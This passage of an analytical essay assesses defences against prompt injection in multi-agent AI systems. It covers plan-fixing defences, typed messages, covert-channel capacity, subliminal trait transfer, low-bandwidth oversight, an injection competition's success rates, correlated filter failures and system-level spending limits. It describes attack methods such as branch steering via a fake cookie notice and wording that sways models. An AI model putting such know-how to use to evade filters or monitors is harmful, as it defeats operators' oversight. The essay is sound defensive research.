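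Fixing a plan in advance can reduce task completion even further. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life. In each task, the agent has to change its plan because of something it finds along the way, and at least one outside instruction is useful, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of four models, so it means little that no attack succeeded against it. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60.0%.

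These models are old, but a better one might not help much, because the difficulty comes from fixing the plan before seeing anything. CaMeL scored respectably on AgentDojo partly because only 6 of the 97 tasks there need a change of plan, by Li and colleagues' count. DRIFT, a defence that can revise its plan, completed 30.0% of the new tasks with GPT-4o and let through 0.8% of attacks. *AgentDyn* did not test typed messages, which don't require a fixed plan. The purchasing agent could read a set of checked fields, change its plan and ask for more.

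A plan can stay fixed if it covers many possibilities in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a request to accept cookies. A quarantined model looks at the screen and identifies which branch applies. Plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of leading models' performance.

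But extra branches in a plan give an attacker more to choose from. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The agent's plan already included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker exploits an existing step in the plan, much as a supplier can lie about delivery without adding a field to the form.

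The simplest reply from defenders of typed messages is that much useful work is narrow. Companies have long bought and sold goods with standard order forms, and a purchasing agent that compares prices, quantities and delivery times may not need much else. This answers the objection well for the company with two agents, but poorly for an agent that does research.

Another reply is that designers can have a language model propose the fields. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model read honest conversations and list the kinds of information that came up. The resulting specifications had between 112 and 217 fields. In a small test with only a quarter of the example conversations, one of 12 manipulation attacks succeeded, which suggests that the method does not need much data. They left out conversations containing attacks, because a model that read these might add fields that only an attacker would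 want, such as a full medical history. A company that learned its fields from real conversations would therefore have to be sure that those conversations were honest, and a person should review the fields. Even then, the list could be incomplete.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the check on message formats fixed even when other safeguards learn from experience, so that mistakes in the learned safeguards cannot remove basic protections. A company could apply this by letting a model suggest new message fields between jobs, but never during one.

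The most flexible option combines unread text with typed answers. The rust warning could stay in a variable that the purchasing agent doesn't read, and the agent could ask a quarantined model whether the brackets are suitable for outdoor use, allowing only "yes", "no" or "not stated" as answers. The designer doesn't have to foresee every question, because the purchasing agent can write new ones as needed, provided it fixes the permitted answers before the quarantined model reads the supplier's page. CaMeL already lets the planner specify the type of answer it wants with each question. In a related design that Willison describes, sub-agents read files and report only whether each one is relevant.

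This recovers much of what a fixed form loses, but each additional answer is another value that a captured model can choose. It also works only for questions the purchasing agent thinks to ask. If the user mentioned a fence, a capable agent would probably ask about rust. It would be less likely to ask whether the supplier is about to discontinue the brackets, which a human buyer would notice when reading the page.

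## How much influence can still pass through a restricted or rewritten message?

A form with ten short fields can carry at most 30 bits, while a 200-word summary can carry more than that through word choice alone. These figures measure how many different messages an attacker could choose from. They are a poor guide to how much harm the worst message would do, because even a single bit can cause harm if it determines whether the company makes a purchase.

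### Counting the choices

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A sender who can pick any one of N messages conveys at most log₂ N bits. Channel capacity is the most information a channel can reliably carry per use, whatever code the sender and receiver agree on.

Suppose the research agent sends the purchasing agent a typed message with ten fields, each of which permits eight values. The number of possible messages is

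8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion,

so each one carries at most 30 bits.

Now suppose it sends a 200-word summary instead, and that once every five words the writer can choose freely between two wordings with the same meaning, such as "costs" and "sells for". That makes 40 choices, and

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

versions of the summary that all state the same facts. The wording can therefore carry 40 bits beyond the summary's plain meaning, and someone who checked only the facts would miss them. Real prose probably offers more choices than this.

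Both figures are upper limits. The supplier would control all 30 bits of the form only if it took over the model that fills in the fields. Otherwise it can lie on its page, but it may have to honour the price it states. It has even less control over the 40 bits of wording, because the research agent chooses the words.

Limiting the size of messages does little to prevent this kind of influence, though, because the decision to buy is only one bit. Even if the form had just a yes-or-no field for whether to recommend the supplier, an attacker who controlled that field could win the order. Small messages protect secrets much better, because an attacker has to get about 64 bits out to steal a random 64-bit encryption key.

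### How much of the supplier is in the answer?

Information-flow control, as in Microsoft's FIDES, tracks whether untrusted text could have influenced a result. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, measure how much of it did. They define contamination as the amount that a user could learn about the untrusted inputs by looking at the trusted inputs and outputs. On average over many runs, it is

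C = I(U_in, T_out | T_in).

Here U_in is the untrusted input (in the purchasing example, the supplier's page), T_in is the trusted input (the company's request) and T_out is the trusted output (the message the purchasing agent reads). I is mutual information, the number of bits one variable reveals about another, and the vertical bar means "given".

A simple example is a program that takes one bit from an attacker and one from a user. It outputs 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A user who entered 1 and sees 0 knows that the attacker also entered 1. If the attacker was equally likely to enter either value, the contamination is one bit.

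The total contamination from repeated messages can be less than the sum of the contamination from each. In another example, the attacker fixes a long binary number and the user chooses which digits to see. Looking at the last digit reveals one bit, and looking at the last two reveals two. A user who does both learns only two bits in total, because they see the last digit twice. Similarly, the purchasing agent can ask for the same price again without giving an unchanged page any more influence. Ten forms about ten different matters, however, could carry up to 300 bits.

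For our purposes, this measure's main weakness is that it also counts honest information. A correct price contaminates the summary as much as a false one, and a summary with no contamination would contain nothing from the supplier's page. The measure can help a designer set a ceiling on influence, but not distinguish manipulation from useful facts.

Clarkson and Schneider also measure suppression, the loss of information that a correct output would have contained. Contamination understates this loss. In Chen's experiments on disappearing rules, planted text made summarizers drop a company's instructions. A spending limit either appears in the summary or doesn't, so dropping it adds at most one bit of contamination, even though the company loses the whole rule.

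Nobody could calculate either quantity exactly for a language model, because that would require knowing how likely the model is to write each possible summary of each possible page. A form's capacity is much easier to calculate, because the designer has listed the permitted values.

### Why governments tolerate some leakage

Computer scientists first studied small hidden flows of information as a threat to secrets. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop the program from leaking that data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the owner still receives a bill, and the program could encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating the leak would take much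 more drastic measures.

Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and reserved the term "covert channel" for things not meant to carry information at all. For example, a program can vary how hard it works, and another program on the same computer can detect the slowdowns. Other activity makes this signal noisy, but a suitable code can still get the data through as long as the effect isn't zero.

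Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything that goes into these channels. The customer would calculate the bill from the vendor's published prices, as in a purchase order, so the program could not influence the amount. Similarly, the company could have an ordinary program write the summary from the checked fields, using fixed sentences and listing suppliers alphabetically. This would remove the 40 bits of wording and any information in the order of the list, but it would leave the 30 bits in the fields. Lampson thought that full enforcement might take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding alternative for customers who could accept some leakage.

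In the 1980s, the US Defense Department accepted some slow covert channels because many are built deeply into a system's design, and closing them can make the system slower for everyone. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, classed rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, but recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

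The department's own specialists later admitted that these thresholds had little basis. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) says that the right limit depends on what the system protects. In one of its examples, a channel carrying 10,000 bits per second would leak 18 of 10,000 satellite photographs of crops in an hour, which the guide considers negligible. But a channel carrying 0.1 bits per second could leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. If the key is in use for eight hours, the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

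Under a control in NIST's more recent catalogue, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, organizations should look for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. This is particularly useful for cross-domain systems. The catalogue sets no universal rate for these channels, but an older version of the control on STIG Viewer has an optional addition under which each organization reduces the bandwidth to a value it chooses.

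Covert channels can also damage integrity. The National Computer Security Center describes a trusted user who runs an unverified accounts-payable program containing hidden malicious code. A less trusted user can send signals to that code to control which cheques the program prints. The supplier wants similar control over the purchasing agent.

Limits in bits per second are poorly suited to this kind of harm. If the research agent sends one 30-bit form an hour, the average rate is about 0.008 bits per second, far below the 1980s guideline's threshold for keeping records. Yet any one of those forms could lead to a bad order. It would be more useful for the company to limit both the number of bits that can influence each decision and the value of that decision.

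### Hidden signals in the wording

Rewriting adds noise to a hidden signal, but a patient reader can compensate for noise by collecting more text. A text watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that identifies a text's origin, shows how. Suppose a writer secretly divides the vocabulary into two halves and favours one of them. About half the words in ordinary text come from the favoured half. If g of a text's n words do, a detector can calculate

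z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

If the favoured half supplies 70% of the words and the detector requires z = 4 to avoid false alarms, it needs about 100 words. If a paraphraser brings the share down to 55%, the excess over chance is a quarter of what it was, and the detector needs 16 times as much text, about 1,600 words. One 200-word summary would be far too short, but eight together would be enough. A paraphraser that removed the pattern completely would leave nothing to detect in any amount of text. Detection therefore depends on how much of the original wording gets through. Even a successful watermark of this kind carries only one bit, which is whether the pattern is present.

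A coded signal usually needs a reader who knows the code. But some recent results suggest that wording can also sway a model that isn't trying to decode anything. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) gave models a short story followed by an unrelated question. Qwen3-8B answered "no" to a moral question 94% of the time after one wording of a six-sentence story, and "yes" 99.93% of the time after another wording that kept the meaning of every sentence. The model had no special training, and neither version contained instructions or relevant evidence.

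They found similar effects across several families of models, including frontier reasoning models, and wordings chosen for one model often pushed others in the same direction. In their larger tests, the story had 20 sentences with ten available wordings each, which gives

20 × log₂ 10 ≈ 66 bits

of choice. Those choices moved another model, Gemma-2-9B, from almost certainly denying that it was conscious to almost certainly affirming it. So a great deal of freedom in the wording bought control over one bit of the answer, which is a poor exchange rate but enough to decide a purchase.

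The purchasing agent is probably harder to sway. The story didn't help the models answer the question, whereas a price comparison gives an agent grounds for its choice. An independent research agent would also replace most of the supplier's wording with its own. An attacker who controls the research agent is a greater risk, because they could choose the wording that the purchasing agent reads while keeping every fact correct, and the summary would still pass a check for faithfulness.

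### Traits that pass through training data

The best-known evidence that hidden influence survives a paraphrase comes from subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait by training on another model's apparently unrelated output. This requires updating the receiving model's weights on thousands of examples, so an agent that only reads a summary does not learn anything this way.

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it produce number sequences, then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though the team had filtered out anything that referred to the trait. Teachers with broadly harmful tendencies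 also passed those on through numbers.

Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with faithful paraphrases, because numbers have no plain meaning to preserve. Their teacher model, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for a particular animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects several times each. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. The researchers then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

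Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher did, and students of the eagle-loving teacher chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were under three points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. Even when the dolphin-loving teacher faithfully paraphrased insults about dolphins, its students chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the result.

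These experiments show that a text can keep its meaning, pass a strict check of that meaning and still carry something else. Gisler and colleagues could not completely rule out subtle differences in meaning. They inspected paraphrases that a second AI judge had flagged, but did not have people systematically check that the rest kept their meaning. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, which acquired a preference for tigers from paraphrased text.

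Later work also shows that the effect is fragile. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), it appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model, although some researchers have transferred traits between different models with a broad range of questions. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models with the usual method of prompting the teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the trait disappears when the student's system prompt changes between training and testing.

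*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. If that is right, other training methods might avoid the effect. But Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's training service, and the paper concentrates on openly available models because OpenAI does not disclose how that service works.

For the company with two agents, subliminal learning would matter mainly if the company trained a new purchasing agent on old summaries, especially if the new agent used the same underlying model as the research agent that wrote them. The hidden trait would come from the research agent, so a supplier would first have to give the research agent that trait or get text from the supplier's own model into the training data.

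### Messages small enough to test

If a message can take only a limited number of forms, it may be possible to test them all. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano develops this idea in *Universality and security amplification*. He starts with a person or model that normally cooperates but might stop after reading the wrong thing, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Security amplification means combining many such agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one member. Simply asking ten copies of the same agent would not achieve this, because the same argument would work on all of them.

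The method is to split each question into smaller ones until no member has to read anything complicated. Members can pass along material that they have not read, much as a privileged model passes variables in the dual-model pattern. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that a certain random but well-meaning process would produce Q. A question that would come up often has low complexity, and an intricate argument designed to mislead has high complexity. The hope is that the simplest successful attack is more complex than anything a member ever has to read. Christiano expects somebody to find a better definition.

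Researchers call the strictest version low-bandwidth oversight. Each overseer, the person or model making the judgements, accepts only a limited set of inputs, so in principle a table of prepared answers could replace it. Christiano estimates that ten people could try about two million questions a year, and that they would search more efficiently by choosing likely attacks instead of random questions. On that basis, Christiano would feel "pretty safe" relying on a set of 10⁸ possible questions containing no attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and is unsure where in between attacks would appear.

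Those figures are about 27 and 100 bits, so the ten-field form, at 30 bits, is close to the size Christiano considers safe. If each test cost a tenth of a cent, trying every form on the purchasing agent would cost about $1 million, which a government might pay for an important system. The number of possible free-text messages grows far too quickly with length to test them all. Two arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10⁸ combinations, and testing only the 2⁴⁰ wordings of one 200-word summary would cost about $1.1 billion.

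The thresholds are one researcher's intuitions about attacks on a careful person, and language models may have more weaknesses than such a person. The tests would also have to cover everything else in the purchasing agent's context, since a form that is harmless alongside one request might be harmful alongside another. They would check for messages that make an agent stop cooperating, but an agent that relies on a false delivery time is still trying to help the company.

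Christiano also recognizes that a group can behave badly even if every member behaves well. One member might describe what the user wants, and another might choose the action that best fits that description. If the description is slightly wrong, the group could pursue the wrong goal. Similarly, small pieces of a supplier's text could add up to an instruction that the group carries out, even though no member read the whole instruction.

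The most serious objection is that some work doesn't divide into small pieces. Translators rely on a feel for whole sentences that they can't fully explain. If nobody is allowed to read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and with enough division the group may know no French and only be able to refer the user to a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss. The hope is that enough limited members could still reason their way to almost anything and consult outside experts for the rest. But each consultation brings back some of the risk that the small messages were meant to remove.

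The purchasing agent would face the same problem with a long supply contract. Whether a clause is fair can depend on a definition 20 pages earlier and an exception 20 pages later. If the agent receives only short answers about individual clauses, it may never ask how they fit together. If it reads the whole contract instead, it is exposed to everything the supplier chose to put in it.

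## Could a sanitizer for natural language be accredited?

A sanitizer that writes free text probably could not meet the requirements for a guard, because nobody can specify which of its outputs are safe, and clean test results cover only the kinds of attack the testers tried. A program that verifies typed messages could meet them, although its approval would not mean that the messages are true. Officials may do better to accredit a whole system in which ordinary software limits what the agents can do, even if the sanitizer fails completely.

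### Five requirements and three designs

The table applies five requirements for guards to three ways of handling the supplier's page: a model that summarizes it, a sanitizer that deletes suspicious sentences, and a program that verifies typed messages.

| Requirement | Summarizing model | Deleting sanitizer | Typed-message verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete specification of what may pass | No; it can write any text | In part; it adds no words, but no rule says which sentences are safe | Yes for format, no for truth |
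| Independent filters | Doubtful; one attack often works on several models | Better if one filter is a model and another uses fixed rules | Yes; separate teams can each write a small program |
| No way around the filters | Yes, if software controls every route | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Predictable failure | No; a manipulated summary can look normal | In part; a missed attack gives no signal | Yes; it rejects anything outside the specification |
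| Retesting after a change | Every test again, since a new model may behave differently throughout | Every test again for a model, fewer for fixed rules | Tests of the changed fields and the code that checks them |

The first requirement matters most. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the public catalogue of controls for guards, includes a control for "fully enumerated formats", which restrict the structure and content of what may pass. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus draws a stricter rule from a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Engineers must model each format down to the exact form in which the data travels, and should generate the checker automatically from that model.

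The form for the supplier's page could meet this standard because its designer has already listed every permitted value. A summary could not, because it is written language, which NIST classes as unstructured data, whose structure gives little help in writing rules about its content. Where a program can't decide what may pass, NIST's alternative is human review, which would be too slow for agents that exchange messages all day.

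A sanitizer that only deletes sentences falls in between. A simple program can confirm that every sentence the sanitizer passes on was on the original page, so the sanitizer cannot add its own instructions. But a page of 50 sentences has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible shortened versions, and nobody has a rule that separates the safe ones from the rest. Deleting can also create a falsehood. If the sanitizer removes a sentence saying that a price has expired, the purchasing agent will read the old price as current.

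### What a clean test result proves

Without a specification, the case for a summarizer has to rest on tests. Suppose it lets through a share p of attacks. The chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

When Wang had Claude models summarize a poisoned web page, all 40 summaries were clean. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.2%. The 40 runs were split evenly between two models, and for either model alone the upper bound is about 14%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, a laboratory would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

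A computer could run 3,000 trials overnight, but the laboratory may learn less from them than the number suggests, because trials that share material provide less evidence than unrelated ones. The 350 clean cases in the test of source labels shared material, so they left an upper bound of 7.1% on the failure rate. With 350 unrelated cases, the bound would have been about 1%.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Testing a sanitizer on three thousand obvious commands would reveal little about how it handles a supplier who keeps editing its page until the summary contains what the supplier wants. Several sanitizers stopped nearly all standard attacks but often failed against stronger ones.

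An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If 0.1% of attacks succeed, a rate that 3,000 clean trials would barely rule out, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real tries aren't independent, because a model that resists one attack will often resist a similar one. But an attacker who learns from each failure can beat these odds.

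Testing can't prove that a file guard or a summarizer is safe. For a file guard, testing only has to support the designers' argument that the output belongs to a limited set of files. A summarizer's designers have no such argument, so test results are the only evidence that it is safe.

### A public competition to break 13 models

The closest public equivalent to a laboratory's attack testing is a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes across 41 scenarios. In each, an agent did a routine job, such as checking a user's email, and the participant controlled one piece of the material it read. In most scenarios, an attack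 counted only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it.

Over about three weeks, 464 people made roughly 272,000 attack attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

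At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker would need about 140 independent tries for an even chance of success. But that rate is an average, and nobody succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. An accreditor would therefore want the rate for the particular harm at issue, such as an unauthorized payment, because the overall rate could be too high or too low for that harm.

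The rates may also be higher than a real attacker could achieve. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off their models' protective filters, which real products often have.

However, requiring concealment lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the requirements for the final message. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in between 1% and 3% of attempts. A company that has lost money will care more about how often the harmful action occurs than about whether the agent reported it.

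The competition has strengths as a model for accreditation. The attackers were outsiders with a reason to succeed, and the organizers hid the models' names from them. Gray Swan shared the full results with the two government institutes but published only a small part of the successful attacks, much as governments keep the flaws of approved guards secret. Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models, which is essential because the models in this one date from 2025 or earlier.

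The competition had no pass mark, though, and no official to decide whether 0.5% is acceptable for a given use. It also tested the agents without a sanitizer in front of them. A laboratory could put a summarizer between the attacker and the agent, run the same competition, and count how many attacks get through.

### Do two models make two filters?

NIST's definition of independent filters covers only their code, libraries and processes. Two language models from different companies easily meet it, but they may still fail on the same attacks.

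*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that engineers should measure independence for each pair of models instead of inferring it from who made them. The argument builds on older research into software reliability. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

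Suppose one attack in ten is hard to detect, and each of two filters misses a tenth of the hard attacks and none of the others. Each filter then misses 1% of all attacks. If their failures were independent across all attacks, the pair would miss one in 10,000. But both filters fail only on hard attacks, so the pair misses one in 1,000, even if their failures are independent among the hard attacks.

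Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure this effect. For two filters that miss an attack with probabilities P(A) and P(B), it becomes

ρ = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

A value of 1 means the filters are independent, and a higher value means they share weaknesses. In the example above, ρ is 10. It can fall below 1 if designers deliberately choose methods with different weaknesses.

The competition gives a rough idea of ρ for real models. Dziemian and colleagues ran a sample of successful attacks against the other models. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the other model. Adding a second model would therefore have stopped about 19% to 56% of them.

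If the second filter were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed on 1.0% of attempts, and the two models failed independently, both would fail on about one attempt in 20,000. With a transfer rate of 44%, both would fail on about one in 450, which makes ρ about 44. This estimate is rough because it rests on a few dozen attacks, and because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another.

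Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A strong model placed behind a weak one may therefore add much more protection than a weak model placed behind a strong one. In the most striking case of shared weakness, 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the cause is how developers generally train models to follow instructions.

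Models also make similar mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. If this also holds for attacks, shared weaknesses could grow as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

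A guard can let any one of its filters block a message instead of requiring a majority vote. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so this rule might catch many attacks that a majority would miss. But if five filters each wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless messages, independently of one another, together they would block about 11%. The rule also works only for filters that accept or reject a message. A second summarizer only rewrites the first one's summary, and a false approval can survive several rounds of rewriting.

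It may be better to combine filters that work in different ways. According to Ghanem, choosing another vendor removes only some of what two models share, since companies train on much of the same public text. Programs with fixed rules and formal proofs can be independent of a model, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. The company could pair a summarizer with a program that checks whether a payment is going to an approved supplier, but no comparable program could check whether a summary is slanted.

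### Routes around the sanitizer

All three designs can meet the no-bypass requirement, because it depends on the software around the sanitizer. The purchasing agent must not be able to open the supplier's page itself or read the research agent's log. However, a system with many agents has many more routes to control.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a paper from a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, tested controls on all of these routes at once. Its six agents analysed financial documents, and the researchers attacked them in 14 ways, with 50 attack texts for each. They tested four controls:

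- signatures on messages between agents, with a record of where each message came from
- a sanitizer at every boundary between agents
- limits on which tools each agent could use
- a monitor that looked for unusual patterns of communication

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with each control alone and with all four together. Agents also had warnings in their system prompts throughout.

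| Controls | Attacks in user input | Attacks in tool output | Attacks in messages between agents | Attacks on the coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signatures | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitizers | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Together, the four controls cut the reported overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. But the figures in the last row average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types, so one of the totals is probably wrong. The improvement is large either way, and no single control came close to it.

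Sanitizers made no difference to attacks in messages between agents, even though they checked those messages too. A classifier that looks for instructions may not help much when agents legitimately instruct each other all the time.

The result for signatures is harder to explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. But if the supplier's page manipulates the research agent into writing a bad summary, the agent's software will still sign it. The signatures may have worked so well because many of the test attacks used forged messages from other agents.

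The test also didn't measure how well the controls would work against a determined attacker. The researchers refined their attacks against the warnings in the system prompts, then kept the attacks fixed when they added the controls. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers might do better. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all date from 2024. Even a 4.2% success rate would give an attacker an 88% chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries.

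### Failures that look like ordinary summaries

NIST requires an organization to decide in advance whether a guard will block, strip, modify or quarantine the data when its filter rejects a file. A typed-message verifier fits this requirement well because it either accepts or rejects each message. A manipulated summarizer usually produces a normal-looking summary, so the surrounding software has no failure to respond to.

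A summarizer's failures are also hard to reproduce. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. If an attack works half the time, a tester who tries it three times has a one-in-eight chance of never seeing it succeed and recording the model as safe. Testers therefore need to repeat each attack many times, whereas a simple verifier gives the same answer to the same message every time.

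Changing the model makes old results unreliable. On the same set of attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model did better, but an accreditor could not have known that in advance. Changing a setting can also change the results. Kimi K2 failed on 30% of attacks with its reasoning mode on and 35% with it off. Resisting the old attacks is also weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

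Accreditors would also need to know exactly which model they had tested. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) points out that a model's name does not identify a fixed set of weights, since the same name can later refer to a different version. A company could keep the approval valid by running its own copy of an open model and never changing it, but attackers would then have years to study a model that the company could not update without new tests.

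Retesting a model is at least faster than retesting a guard. Software can repeat thousands of old attacks in hours, and the competition found thousands of new ones in weeks, whereas a laboratory needs months to test a guard.

### What governments advise

Official advice so far treats filtering as a way to reduce the risk, and warns against relying on it. In the December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that compares prompt injection with SQL injection, David C tells security teams to expect some risk to remain whatever product or appliance they buy, and to distrust any product sold as able to "stop" prompt injection. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

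David C recommends putting more effort into safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the system can do. If an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk, it should consider not using a language model for that job. The history of SQL injection is a warning. That problem was solvable, but attacks still peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, because so many websites had gone online without protection.

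In May 2026, cyber security agencies from five countries published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies include the NSA and the British centre (CISA, 2026), which also set requirements or publish guidance for guards. They tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. They recommend checking and sanitizing all input, but say this can only "partially mitigate" common risks.

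The guidance also describes reliable validation as "nearly impossible", because current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real use. It states that analysing components separately is insufficient, because many security problems arise from how the components interact. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that assurance methods must develop alongside agents' capabilities.

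The guidance suggests having redundant agents check each other's outputs and having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This recommendation looks weak given the evidence on shared failures, because one attack may persuade all the agents if they run on similar models. For high-stakes actions, the guidance also calls for a person's approval, which is safer as long as that person looks at more than the agents' own summaries.

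None of this rules out stricter requirements for language models in the NSA's own cross domain standards, which the public can't see.

### Approving the system instead of the sanitizer

Even if an accreditor can't limit what a summary contains, they can limit what happens after the purchasing agent reads it. Suppose the payment software accepts only orders to approved suppliers, for at most $500 each and ten a day, and a person reviews the orders every evening. No matter how an attacker manipulates the agent, the company can't spend more than $5,000 before the reviewer has a chance to notice.

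This applies the reasoning behind content reconstruction to actions instead of files. Engineers can ask whether the company could survive the worst action, or combination of actions, that the payment software permits, even if they don't know how an attacker might cause it. They can also test the software with ordinary methods, since it is a conventional program with a specification. The sanitizer would still make bad orders less common, but the limit would hold even if the sanitizer failed every time.

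The tool limits in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* illustrate the difference. By themselves, they reduced the average success rate of attacks only from about 31% to 26%, so a ranking based only on overall success rates would put them last. But in the tests they stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, because the surrounding infrastructure refused the request even when an attacker had fully taken over the agent.

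But such limits are easy to get wrong. Singh and Srinivasa studied a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. In their main tests, isolating the agent from the network prevented all observed harm but cut the number of ordinary tasks completed to 6 of 8 in one set and 12 of 24 in another. When other software made approved uploads on the agent's behalf, the legitimate reports went through again, but secrets that an injected instruction had told the agent to add also went through, because the rule covered only where an upload went, not what it contained.

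They then tried checking the contents. A check for lines copied from secret files missed secrets that the agent sent in a slightly different form. A stricter check specified the whole message, as a typed-message verifier does, and allowed only one exact format. It blocked both attacks but also both harmless reports, whose formatting was slightly different. After they made it tolerate such differences, it accepted the harmless reports and still blocked the attacks. That last test had only four runs, and Singh and Srinivasa say their small studies don't establish general resistance.

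The strongest objection to approving a system because of its limits is that it can still do harm within them. The purchasing agent could spend its $5,000 on brackets that rust, and do it again the next day if the reviewer relies on the same slanted summaries. A company can decide to accept that loss, just as an official accepts the remaining risk of a guard. An acceptable limit would be much harder to set for an agent that gives medical advice or briefs a minister, because the damage depends on what people believe and do afterwards.

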